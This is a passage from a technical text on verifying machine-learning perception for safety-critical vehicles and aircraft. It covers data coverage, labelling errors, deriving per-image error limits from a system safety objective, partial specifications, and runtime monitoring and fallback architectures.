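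r = (required combinations with at least one data point) / (all required combinations),

and it must equal 1. If it doesn't, the procedure produces a list of the missing combinations, and engineers run new scenarios to fill them.

Dividing relative altitude into 100 bins, the climb rate of each aircraft into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60 gives about 6.1 million combinations, even before counting the system's previous advisory. Many of these combinations cannot physically lead to a conflict. For example, if the aircraft will pass each other in a few seconds, they can conflict only if the difference in their altitudes is already small. In the case study, rules that exclude such combinations reduced the number to check by about 60%.

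For a pedestrian detector, engineers might use 5-metre bins for distances up to 40 metres and 20-metre bins beyond that. But a covered bin means much less here than in collision avoidance. The aircraft system's complete input is altitude, climb rates, time and the previous advisory, so two points in a narrow bin are similar. But two images of a pedestrian at 30 metres in light rain can differ in millions of pixels. Even for the aircraft system, Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee.

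*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) checks whether the data are representative before checking whether they are complete, because data added to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier completeness check. That reason is weak if engineers only add data, since covered combinations stay covered. The stronger reason for repeating the checks is that adding data to cover rare combinations makes the dataset less representative.

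Coverage counts all images in a bin equally, but some are far more likely to expose a fault. Sahu and Carlan add images to an existing test set, measure the predictor's performance again and take a drop as a sign that the new images are good test cases. In two case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, performance dropped as intended. Testers still have to check that the added images are realistic, because a predictor will also perform badly on scenes that will never occur in use.

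### Labels that change

All of these methods assume that the labels are right, but people don't always agree with their own earlier labels. In an experiment by Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), reported in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, 81.7% of their labels stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, and the labels of six of the nine changed significantly. These details are from Amershi (2016), *Better Machine Learning Through Data*. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also cite the experiment, but date it to 2019.

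Kulesza and colleagues attribute such changes to "concept evolution", in which people's idea of a category changes as they see more examples. Someone labelling pedestrians may not think about a cyclist pushing a bicycle until one appears in the 150th image, and may by then have labelled similar cases differently.

For the test oracle, this limits how small an error rate testers can measure. Suppose the labels are yes-or-no answers, each has the same probability a of being right, and the errors in the two sessions are independent. Then the two labels agree with probability

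a² + (1 − a)² = 0.817, so a ≈ 0.90.

About one label in ten would be wrong, so even a perfect predictor would agree with only about 90% of the labels and fail SMIRK's accuracy requirement of 93%. People will surely agree more often about a pedestrian in full view than about a web page. They are likely to disagree most about distant or half-hidden people, which are the cases that most need testing. Consistent labels can also be inaccurate, because a labeller can make the same mistake twice.

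Labelling errors can also make a predictor look better than it is. Suppose a set of images contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the labellers overlook 20 of them in fog. The detector misses the same 20 and 10 others. The test counts 10 misses among 980 labelled pedestrians, or 1.0%, but the true miss rate is 3%. Having a second person label the same images may not help if fog hides the same pedestrians from both.

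Kulesza and colleagues built a tool that lets labellers sort the examples in each category into named groups and move the groups later. People labelled more consistently with it. For pedestrians, the groups might include people in wheelchairs, people on scooters and pictures of people on posters. If the safety team later decides that scooter riders count as pedestrians, it can relabel the whole group at once. Grouping can't recover people whom the labellers missed in the fog. To find them, testers need a source of labels that does not depend on the camera image, such as a simulator or a record of where people stood during a staged test.

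## Deriving an error limit per image from a system safety target

Readers cannot recalculate the error limits in the stop-sign and lane-keeping studies from the hazard. They can check most of Pai's derivation for the network that detects "No Entry" signs from a taxiing aircraft. It starts from a figure in aviation guidance and ends with a limit that allows the network to miss a sign in 10% of images. The mathematics is simple, so the step that fails is easy to find.

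The network is part of an aircraft emergency braking system that Pai adapted from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, the network detects signs in each image, and ordinary code combines the results from 12 images. If that code confirms a sign, a controller alerts the crew. The alert should keep the aircraft from entering a one-way taxiway in the wrong direction or straying onto a road. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai's analysis covers only the alert.

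### The quantitative safety objective

A quantitative safety objective is an upper limit on the average probability of an adverse event per flight, usually expressed per flight hour or per operation. Engineers list the ways a function can fail, rate each by its worst credible effect, and take the limit from regulatory guidance, which sets lower limits for more severe effects. Pai keeps Dmitriev and colleagues' rating of "minor" for an alert malfunction. This category covers effects such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, and its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

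The rating is this mild because the pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, and the alert helps only if they are distracted. A system that replaced the pilots' lookout would probably get a more severe rating for the same missed sign, and every number below would then have to be stricter.

Aviation engineers normally allocate failure probabilities only to hardware, which breaks at rates they can estimate. For software, they set a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously developers must work to find and correct errors. Pai expects regulators to require both a failure probability and an assurance level for learned components. A frozen network's failure probability is how often the aircraft encounters images that the network gets wrong.

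### The fault tree

A fault tree begins with an unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. At the top of Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert, either a false alert or a missing one. The cause may be the cockpit warning system, other hardware, or the braking controller. The controller may have received a wrong result from the learned component, which can confirm an absent sign or fail to confirm a present one. The tree leaves out errors in conventional software, as is usual in aviation.

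The system has a single channel with no backup, so any one of these faults is enough to cause a malfunction. The probability of a malfunction is therefore roughly the sum of the probabilities of its causes, and each cause gets a share of the total. For missed signs, Pai uses the share set by Dmitriev and colleagues, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. They assumed that an average flight lasts four hours and encounters two No Entry signs, so the limit for each sign is half that share, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which fits one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

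### From a missed sign to a missed image

At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres per second. The pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20. The system has to look for signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise one. Pai's 12 images fit into this time at about ten images per second.

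The code confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images show a detection, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss on each image, and the images are independent of each other, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the missed ones. For p = 0.1 the terms are:

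| Images missed | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 | 3.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 9 | 220 | 1.60 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 1,586 | 5.02 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. A miss probability of about 0.124 would raise it to that limit, and Pai requires 0.1 to leave a margin. The margin is smaller than it looks because the largest term contains p to the seventh power. A network that misses 12.4% of images instead of 10% misses four times as many signs.

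The limit also depends on how many detections the code requires. By the same formula, the network could miss the sign in about 17% of images if five detections were required, 8.3% if seven were, and 49% if only one was. The calculation gives no reason to require six detections rather than one. A higher threshold is meant to prevent false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work.

### The requirements in full

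Pai writes ten requirements, but several are the same requirement turned round, such as a miss rate of at most 10% and a recall of at least 90%. Most of their content fits into four rows:

| Applies to | Precondition | Input | Required output | Permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned component | A No Entry sign is present | 12 successive images | Sign confirmed | Fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations |
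| Confirmation code | None | 12 results from the network | Confirmed if 6 or more are detections, otherwise not confirmed | None |
| Network in use | The image contains a No Entry sign | One image | A detection with the correct box and class | At most 12.4% of images |
| Network in testing | The same, for images from a representative test set | One image | The same | At most 10% of images |

Further preconditions apply to all four rows. The camera must work, be calibrated and be firmly mounted. The images must arrive uncorrupted and in the right order, and preprocessing must not add anything misleading. The scene must contain no other object that the network could mistake for a No Entry sign.

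The second row is a complete specification in Salay and Czarnecki's sense because its rule fixes the output for each of the 4,096 possible combinations of twelve yes-or-no results. A tester can run all of them. The other rows are harder to test because they concern images, and they permit a share of failures without specifying which images may fail.

One of the ten requirements doesn't fit with the rest. It limits the "tolerable miss ratio", the share of missed images in each group of 12, to 0.187. Pai obtains this number by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses and dividing by 12:

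(1.2 + 1.04) / 12 ≈ 0.187.

Since 0.187 × 12 is about 2.2, a group with three misses violates the requirement, although the confirmation code tolerates six. A network with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 and independent errors would have three or more misses in 11% of groups. If the ratio is instead an average over many groups, the requirement is redundant, because the 10% limit is stricter.

### Twelve images of the same sign

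The binomial formula assumes that successive images are independent, as does the lane detector's limit on frames without a detection. Pai admits that this assumption is false for video. The aircraft moves only about a metre and a half between images.

Detectors do make some errors that are nearly independent. *Albireo* (2026), on video object detection, describes "flicker", in which a detector loses a visible object for a frame for reasons such as motion blur or a change in light. Its system retains a recently confident detection through at most two such misses in a row. Pai's rule of 6 out of 12 also handles flicker well.

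EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, distinguishes isolated errors from more troublesome ones that tend to persist across frames. If a network fails on an image because of an isolated quirk, changing a single pixel may correct the error, and the network is no more likely to fail on the next frame than on any other. If it fails because the scene itself is hard or is rare in the training data, it will probably fail on the next frame too. The report suggests measuring the error on subsets of the input space to find where the network is weak.

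*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how much the assumption that misses are independent can matter. In one example, a laser-based detector had found a car for some time, then missed it for three time steps, probably because the car was distant and its black surfaces absorbed the laser light. The detector then found the car again. Suppose the tracking software had calculated a 99.9% probability that the car existed before the misses. If the software treats misses as independent, with a probability of 5% each, the probability that the car exists drops to 11% after three misses. If it accounts for misses tending to persist, the probability is still 87.5%.

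A derivation for cars has the same weakness as Pai's. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki, Kuwajima and colleagues (2021) consider a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more frames without braking can cause a crash. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses, out of at most 55 frames. They use a binomial formula and measured miss rates to calculate that at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches would have that many misses.

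They consider independence appropriate only for typical cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame, so they propose separate formulas for the two cases. If one stopped car in 10,000 were of a kind that the detector never recognises, this alone would add another 1 in 10,000 to the bound and double it. The miss rate per frame would rise by only a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a test.

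*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same scenario and numbers of frames, but counts every missed car inside a region of interest as hazardous. This avoids the independence assumption, though it also treats many harmless flickers as hazards.

### Pai's reply

Pai's first argument for keeping the binomial model is that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, because he derived them from it. In his view, random errors lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so limits based on random errors describe the worst tolerable case. Any network that meets these limits should then also meet the objective, even if its errors are systematic.

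Pai also argues that the model only defines the requirements. Independence would matter if engineers also used the model to verify them, but Pai rules this out and requires engineers to test the component against all ten requirements with realistic, correlated data.

The first argument is wrong, as a few calculations that are not in Pai's paper show. A network could detect 90% of signs in all 12 images and miss the other 10% in all 12. It would miss 10% of images, which meets every per-image limit, but it would also miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the objective.

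This is an extreme case, and a beta-binomial model covers the ground between it and full independence. In this model, every approach to a sign has its own miss probability, which is high for a faded sign and low for a new one. It varies between approaches according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and within one approach the images are independent. The probability of i misses is

C(12, i) · B(i + α, 12 − i + β) / B(α, β),

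where B is the beta function. If p is the average miss probability and ρ the correlation between any two images of the same approach, then α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 8.1. Adding up the probabilities of 7 to 12 misses gives the share of signs missed. In every row of the following table, the network misses exactly 10% of images.

| Correlation | Probability of a miss, given a miss on another image of the same sign | Signs missed | Multiple of the objective |
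|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.005% | 0.25 |
| 0.011 | 11% | 0.02% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.22% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.81% | 41 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 7.3% | 363 |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 500 |

A correlation of 0.011 uses up all of Pai's margin. At a correlation of 0.1, which is modest for images taken a tenth of a second apart, the network misses about 40 times as many signs as the objective allows. To meet the objective at that correlation, it could miss the sign in only about 0.9% of images instead of 10%.

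The model simplifies by assuming the same correlation between the first and last images as between neighbouring ones, whereas in a real approach neighbouring images should be more alike. Pai gives no measured correlation for sign detectors, so the table does not show the true figure. Engineers could estimate the correlation from recorded approaches by comparing how often misses occur together to how often they would if they were independent.

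The network could lose more signs than it would if its misses were completely correlated. With p = 0.1, it misses an average of 1.2 images per approach, and losing a sign takes at least seven misses. It would therefore lose the most signs, 1.2/7 or 17%, if its misses always came in groups of exactly seven. It would lose none if it never missed more than two images in any approach. A miss rate of 10% per image is thus compatible with missing anywhere from 0% to 17% of signs.

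The same reasoning gives a limit per image that is safe whatever the correlation:

12p / 7 ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴, so p ≤ 0.00012.

This limit is more than 800 times stricter than Pai's, and a network that has to recognise a sign at 85 metres in any permitted weather probably can't meet it.

Pai's second argument is stronger. The ten requirements include the one stated per taxi operation, and a component that misses 10% of signs will fail it in a test with enough real approaches. But correlated data don't help if the tester only counts images, because the all-or-nothing network still misses 10% of images on recorded video and passes. The tester has to group the images by approach, run the confirmation code on each group and count the missed signs. Pai's calculated test-set size of 26,393 is for independent images, so the tester can't use it to decide how many approaches to record.

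The limit per image therefore cannot replace the requirement per encounter. The team that trains the network may receive only the requirements on single images, and it could meet all of them yet deliver a network that makes the component fail. The limit is still useful for rejecting weak networks early. A network that misses 20% of images will almost certainly miss too many signs, because errors in video tend to cluster.

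Errors on single images can also be a poor guide to what the aircraft does. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) examined TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images. TaxiNet sometimes mistook other runway markings for the centreline, which led to system failures. The researchers also tried labelling images by the size of the network's error, but these labels did not reliably identify the images that cause system failures.

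### False alarms and robustness

Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false detections. The derivation also allocates the entire 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit to missed signs, although in the fault tree that limit covers any malfunction of sign detection, including confirming a sign where there is none. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) treats false alarms as a reliability issue, where reliability means uninterrupted service, and notes that reliability and safety can conflict. Here both kinds of error count as malfunctions of the same alert, so they have to share one limit.

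The code should wait for six detections to limit false alarms. Suppose the network reports a sign in 1% of images that contain none, and these errors are independent from one image to the next. If one detection triggered an alert, 11% of groups of 12 such images would produce a false alert. With a threshold of six, fewer than one group in a billion would.

That second figure is again too optimistic. Motro and Ghosh expect most false detections around vehicles to come from stationary features of a place, seen from a certain angle. A round red advertisement beside a taxiway could trigger a detection in all 12 images every time an aircraft passes. Pai's preconditions exclude such objects, but an airport may well have them. Pilots would then soon learn to ignore the alert at that spot.

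For future work, Pai suggests a multinomial model, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes per image, so that false detections and wrong classifications can have their own probabilities. He also mentions beta distributions to express uncertainty about the measured error rates. The beta-binomial calculation above instead uses a beta distribution to describe how much the miss rate varies between approaches.

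The requirements also do not cover robustness, the network's performance on disturbed or abnormal images. Pai argues that robustness failures result from an incomplete description of the operating domain and its inputs. He proposes including abnormal images in that description and dividing the permitted error into two parts, one for abnormal images and one for the rest. The advantage is that abnormal images then count towards the limit.

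But adding the two parts treats an error that lasts a whole approach the same as errors scattered over many approaches. Suppose low sun hides the sign in every image on 1% of taxi operations, and the network misses the sign in about 9% of images on the other operations. The total error is still about 10%, which meets the limit, but the glare alone makes the aircraft miss 1% of signs, 50 times the objective. Many abnormal conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens, last much longer than 1.2 seconds, so robustness needs its own limit per encounter.

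### The earlier derivation

Dmitriev and colleagues derived a limit for the same system a year earlier. According to Pai, they gave little justification for using a Poisson distribution and acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. Their limit was a miss probability of at most 0.19 per image, and they required five detections for confirmation. With these values and 12 images, the binomial formula gives a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ that the system misses a sign. This is twice the objective, and about equal to the allocation before it was halved for the two signs per flight.

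Pai also corrects the fault tree by Dmitriev and colleagues, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. A sign can go unreported while all the equipment is working. Learned components usually fail this way, and engineers who look only for broken equipment would overlook it.

More usefully, Pai moves the code that combines the 12 results from the braking controller into the learned component, which consisted of the network alone in the earlier study. The component's output is then a confirmed or missed sign rather than a detection in a single image. Engineers can therefore apply the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly to that output and test the component on whole approaches, without assuming anything about how errors on successive images are related.

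## Rules that every output must satisfy

An error limit such as "at most 10% of images" doesn't specify which images a predictor may get wrong, and testers can check it only on labelled images. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want engineers to also write rules that the output must satisfy for every possible input. In their version of the ISO 26262 clause on software safety requirements, a learned component needs a data specification and "the strongest partial behavioural specification" that engineers can write. The stronger the behavioural specification is, the less the component's behaviour depends on training examples alone.

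### Necessary and sufficient conditions

For a classifier F that answers "yes" or "no", such a rule can take two forms. If an input x meets a sufficient condition S, the answer must be "yes". If x does not meet a necessary condition N, the answer must be "no":

S(x) ⇒ F(x) = yes

not N(x) ⇒ F(x) = no

Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. Their necessary condition is an object less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. Testers can derive expected outputs from both:

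| Object in the image | Standing body | Under 8 feet | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult at the kerb, fully visible | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian |
| Bus | No | No | Not a pedestrian |
| Person in a wheelchair | No | Yes | Open |
| Person whose head is behind a sign | No | Yes | Open |
| Litter bin | No | Yes | Open |
| Mannequin in a shop window | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian, which is wrong |
| Person on stilts | Yes | No | Both answers at once |

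The height limit gives testers a boundary, as the speed rule did. At a precision of one centimetre, the expected output for an object 2.44 metres tall is "no". The rule doesn't determine the output for an object 2.43 metres tall, so testers can write a test for only one side of the boundary.

The two conditions leave many of the hard cases undecided. SMIRK's detector did worst on pedestrians partly outside the image, few of whom show a complete body. Except in cases involving stilts or mannequins, a detector that reports every object under 8 feet, including litter bins, would satisfy both conditions, and so would one that reports only complete standing bodies and misses every wheelchair user.

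Salay and Czarnecki (2019), in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications*, mention a person on stilts as an exception to the height rule, which is a necessary condition. But this person also has a standing body, which is a sufficient condition. The two conditions then require opposite answers, so no predictor can satisfy both. Salay and Czarnecki's definition requires a partial specification to allow at least one output for each legal input, so this pair of conditions doesn't qualify. Engineers should check that every input meeting the sufficient condition also meets the necessary one.

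Salay and Czarnecki require both conditions to hold only "with high likelihood". This is realistic, but it gives up much of the advantage of a rule, because a single counterexample no longer proves a fault and testers again need an error rate. The 2019 paper also suggests default rules, under which a pedestrian has two legs unless there is evidence otherwise, and hierarchies, in which a predictor that cannot confidently classify something as a "pedestrian" can still report a "moving object". The hierarchy is more useful for safety because a car can brake for a moving object without identifying it.

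### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki also write their sufficient condition in logical notation. The image must contain two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and each part has its own term, such as Leg(l) for a leg l. Another term requires the legs, arms and torso to be connected. The formula doesn't match the sentence it formalises, though it looks exact. It omits the standing posture and doesn't connect the head to the body.

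Engineers could easily correct that. The harder problem is that a program that receives pixels cannot evaluate Leg(l) without a definition of a leg, and a leg is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. It affects the height condition less, since a laser sensor can measure an object's height without identifying the object. But the software still has to determine where the object ends. If it merges a person with the lorry behind them into one object over 8 feet tall, the rule requires the answer "not a pedestrian".

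Grounding is easier in a test than on the road. A simulator stores the position of each figure's head and legs, and human labellers can see them. Testers can therefore use the body-part condition to build test cases, even though the car can't evaluate it while driving.

For use on the road, Salay and Czarnecki suggest part-based body models. Software fits a wire frame of connected body parts to the image, and the condition holds if the frame fits. People can inspect how the parts connect, but the model still learns what each part looks like partly from examples. The check therefore relies on a trained model's detection of legs, which can be wrong. If the detector learned from similar images, it and the body model may both fail on the same person in a long coat.

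Another proposal is to base rules on context. For example, a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road and cannot be in a shop window, where a human figure may be a mannequin. A map and a distance sensor are enough to check the first rule. The second is risky because a system that misjudged depth would dismiss a real pedestrian walking past the window.

Engineers can also check many outputs together against a known pattern, such as the distribution of pedestrians' heights. Suppose that 10% of pedestrians on a route are small children, and that a detector misses half of them but nobody else. Children then make up about 53 of every 1,000 reports instead of 100, a much larger difference than chance would explain. This check needs no labels, so it is a good addition to the others. But engineers must know the true share of children, which is higher near a school, and a detector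 that missed half of all pedestrians regardless of height would pass.

### Checking data and choosing a model

Some rules avoid the grounding problem because they relate outputs only to each other. For example, a program can check, without examining the image, that no traffic light is labelled both red and green.

*Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, describes a dataset of 22 driving videos with 243 such rules. Each box in the videos can have any of 41 labels for the road user, its actions and its location, and the rules define which combinations are possible. Some of the dataset's labels break these rules, such as the rule that a vehicle cannot be both incoming and outgoing. Checking labels against the rules takes almost no effort and finds labelling errors before anyone trains a model.

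Six models trained on these videos did much worse. At least 89% of predictions broke at least one rule, whatever the threshold for returning a label. One model correctly labelled a traffic light as red, then labelled the same light both red and green one frame later. Giunchiglia and colleagues conclude that developers should take such rules into account at every stage, starting with data collection. However, the rules can only expose contradictions, so a predictor that labels every red light as green breaks no rule about combinations of colours.

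A specification can also guide the choice of model. Salay and Czarnecki's 2019 paper gives the example of AVOD, an object detector that starts from template boxes that are tall and narrow for pedestrians but wide and low for cars. These boxes help it detect typical pedestrians but may make it worse at finding someone who has fallen in the road.

### Adding rules to training

Developers can make a network more likely to obey a rule by adding a penalty to the loss function. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, compare this with a special output layer that makes violations impossible. The penalty is

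L = −log Σ Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x),

where p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the i-th output. The sum runs over all combinations of outputs that satisfy the rules, so it is the probability that the network obeys them.

Suppose a network gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.6, and treats the two as independent. It violates the rule against showing both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the penalty is −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78. Training reduces this number, but the network can still report both colours afterwards. The output layer instead sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and scales up the rest:

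| Traffic light | Network alone | With the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 36% | 78% |
| Green only | 6% | 13% |
| Neither | 4% | 9% |
| Both | 54% | 0% |

The layer guarantees that outputs obey the rule, even if the rule is wrong. For example, British traffic lights show red and amber together before they turn green. If a rule allowed only one colour at a time, a predictor with the layer could never report that signal, but one trained with a penalty for breaking the rule could still learn to report it.

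A rule can also be too weak. Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". Of the eight possible combinations of these three conditions, the rule excludes only the one in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car does not move forward, so a car that drives through a red light satisfies it. For safety, engineers need the converse, that the car moves forward only if the light is green and the road is clear.

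Bortolotti and colleagues also had language models translate written descriptions into logical rules. The rules were often similar to experts' formulas, but their quality depended on how detailed the description was. Mistakes in syntactically valid formulas sometimes had little effect on the final predictions. This is only mildly reassuring for safety, because a rule that wrongly excludes a rare output hardly changes average accuracy.

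Training with large sets of rules used to take too much memory for ordinary hardware. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, reports a method that reduces memory use from over 100 GiB to under 25 GiB, which fits on a modern graphics processor.

A more fundamental problem is that a network can satisfy a rule without learning what its terms mean. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained digit classifiers without any labelled images of a 6, instead supplying the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in a rotated image. Similarly, a network can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never reporting a pedestrian.

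*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that learns to stop for pedestrians and red lights. Both require the same action, so the network may report a red light when there is a pedestrian and still stop correctly. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes such confusions to symmetries in the rules. Mistaking a pedestrian for a red light becomes dangerous if a new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrians are on the road. The confusion also undermines formal proofs, because a proof that the car always stops for a "pedestrian" is about the network's output of that name, which may not correspond to people.

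Takemura and Inoue significantly reduced both kinds of shortcut in their digit experiments by tying each network output to exactly one term in the rules. Labeling each concept directly is a more obvious remedy, and training data for pedestrian detectors usually includes such labels. Shortcuts are a greater risk for systems that learn only from driving decisions.

### Verifying the trained model

Salay and Czarnecki's 2019 paper includes falsification, a search for inputs that break a rule, among the methods that can guarantee a model meets a partial specification. But a search that finds no violations gives a guarantee only if it covered every input. Proving that a model satisfies a rule about pedestrians would first require defining the rule's precondition in pixels, so testing is usually the practical option.

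Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, generate test images from the written rule. One of their rules is that an image of a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must get the label of some kind of bird. The method has three steps:

1. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about the training images, such as whether the animal has feathers. For driving scenes, a program derives the answers from a map of the objects and lanes.
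2. The researchers fine-tune an image generator on the images that meet the rule's precondition.
3. The generator produces new images, and a program checks whether the predictor's output obeys the rule.

Any of 59 bird labels satisfies the bird rule, so the test doesn't need an exact label for each image. Mozumder and colleagues applied the method to 23 rules on four datasets and found that the images were realistic and varied, and exposed faults. Their approach is the most practical answer to the grounding problem so far, but it relies on two more trained models. For example, if the generator produces a bat instead of a bird, a predictor that correctly gives the image a non-bird label will fail the test.

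The rules also need review. One forbids the car to accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Mozumder and colleagues intend it to be weaker than Virginia's law on following distance, so that every violation of the rule also violates the law. They compare the 10 metres with the distance a car covers in two to four seconds. But below 18 km/h a car covers less than 10 metres in two seconds, so a car moving off in a queue could break the rule while driving properly. Taken literally, another rule requires the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead, even if a pedestrian is crossing.

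In *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) avoids having to define "car" by starting with a rule for the whole system, such as that the vehicle must always stay more than a minimum distance from any object. A simulator can check this rule without interpreting an image. In an emergency braking example, the rule distinguished a harmless misclassification from one that created a hazard. The predictor still needs its own specification, because the vehicle can also break the rule if its brakes are weak.

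### Monitoring outputs in operation

A car can check some rules while it drives. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) uses the predicted position, size and heading of a vehicle to calculate what the radar should measure. A monitor then compares this with the actual radar points, and a large difference suggests the prediction is wrong. The check relies on a second sensor and needs no labels.

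Such a monitor can check only the objects that the predictor reports. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for laser-based detectors, notes that a missed object may leave no candidate detection. A high confidence score is also not enough to trust a detection, because detectors make confident errors.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to recognise images in which a detector misses someone. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects the image if they differ too much. On a standard set of 2,693 photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of people. With the monitor's threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of people in the images the monitor accepted. With three methods that detect only unfamiliar images, the figure was between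 65.1% and 65.5%.

This is a substantial improvement, but the monitor only marked images that the car should not rely on. It did not find any of the people the detector missed, and in the accepted images the detector still missed 15.5% of people without warning. Recall among accepted images averaged only 34.2% across six sets of unusual images. Most of those sets, such as cartoons and tattoos, hardly matter to a car. Recall was 71.4% on the set with rain, snow and fog, which does matter.

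A rule can also run before the predictor. Salay and Czarnecki call this a gated architecture. Ordinary code classifies every object that fails a necessary condition or meets a sufficient one, and only the remaining objects go to the predictor. The component's output then always satisfies the rule. But if the code merges a person with a lorry, it rejects the combined object as too tall to be a person, and the predictor can't correct the mistake because it never receives the object.

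### Braking for any object

Salay and Czarnecki propose a design they call a safety envelope, based on the stricter requirement to "detect any object", which conventional code can meet. A conventional object detector runs alongside the trained pedestrian detector, and only the conventional detector supplies safety-critical information. The trained detector may improve the driving within the safety envelope, for example by making the car slow down earlier near a pavement full of people.

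The drawback is that the car brakes for harmless objects, such as a plastic bag or a cardboard box. If it encounters 1,000 objects less than 8 feet tall in its path and 100 of them are pedestrians, it brakes unnecessarily up to 900 times. Salay and Czarnecki describe the aim as a zero error rate, but this rate can cover only missed objects, and it can be zero only if the sensors miss none. In SMIRK, the design would replace missed pedestrians with ghost braking. It is more suitable for slow vehicles or for cars that can respond by slowing gently.

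The trained detector's confidence does not affect safety in this design. Engineers may want to let the detector cancel the braking when it is confident that an object is a plastic bag. That would remove many false alarms, but it would make the detector safety-critical again, because a confident error could cause the car to hit someone.

### Switching to a conservative rule

In the second design, the trained detector classifies objects when its confidence is high. When its confidence is low, a simple rule takes over and treats every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki adapted this design from the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed for control systems.

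Suppose the detector is confident about 90 of the 100 pedestrians and 810 of the 900 other objects. Among these 900 confident cases, it misses two pedestrians and raises four false alarms. Among the 100 cases where it is uncertain, it would miss five pedestrians and raise nine false alarms if it had to decide alone.

| Design | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector alone | 7 | 13 |
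| Conservative rule at low confidence | 2 | 94 |
| Brake for any object | 0 | 900 |

The fallback prevents five misses but causes 81 more false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the car responds. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, the car assumes that the object may move unpredictably and plans a more cautious route, which is far less disruptive than an emergency stop.

The two remaining misses are confident errors, which the fallback cannot prevent. If glare made the detector report high confidence for every object, the fallback would never start and the car would miss all seven pedestrians again. If the detector reported low confidence for every object, the car would treat all 900 harmless objects as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki note that a common measure of confidence, the distance from the classifier's decision boundary, is less reliable for rarer inputs. The fallback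 may therefore fail to start in the unusual situations where it is most needed.

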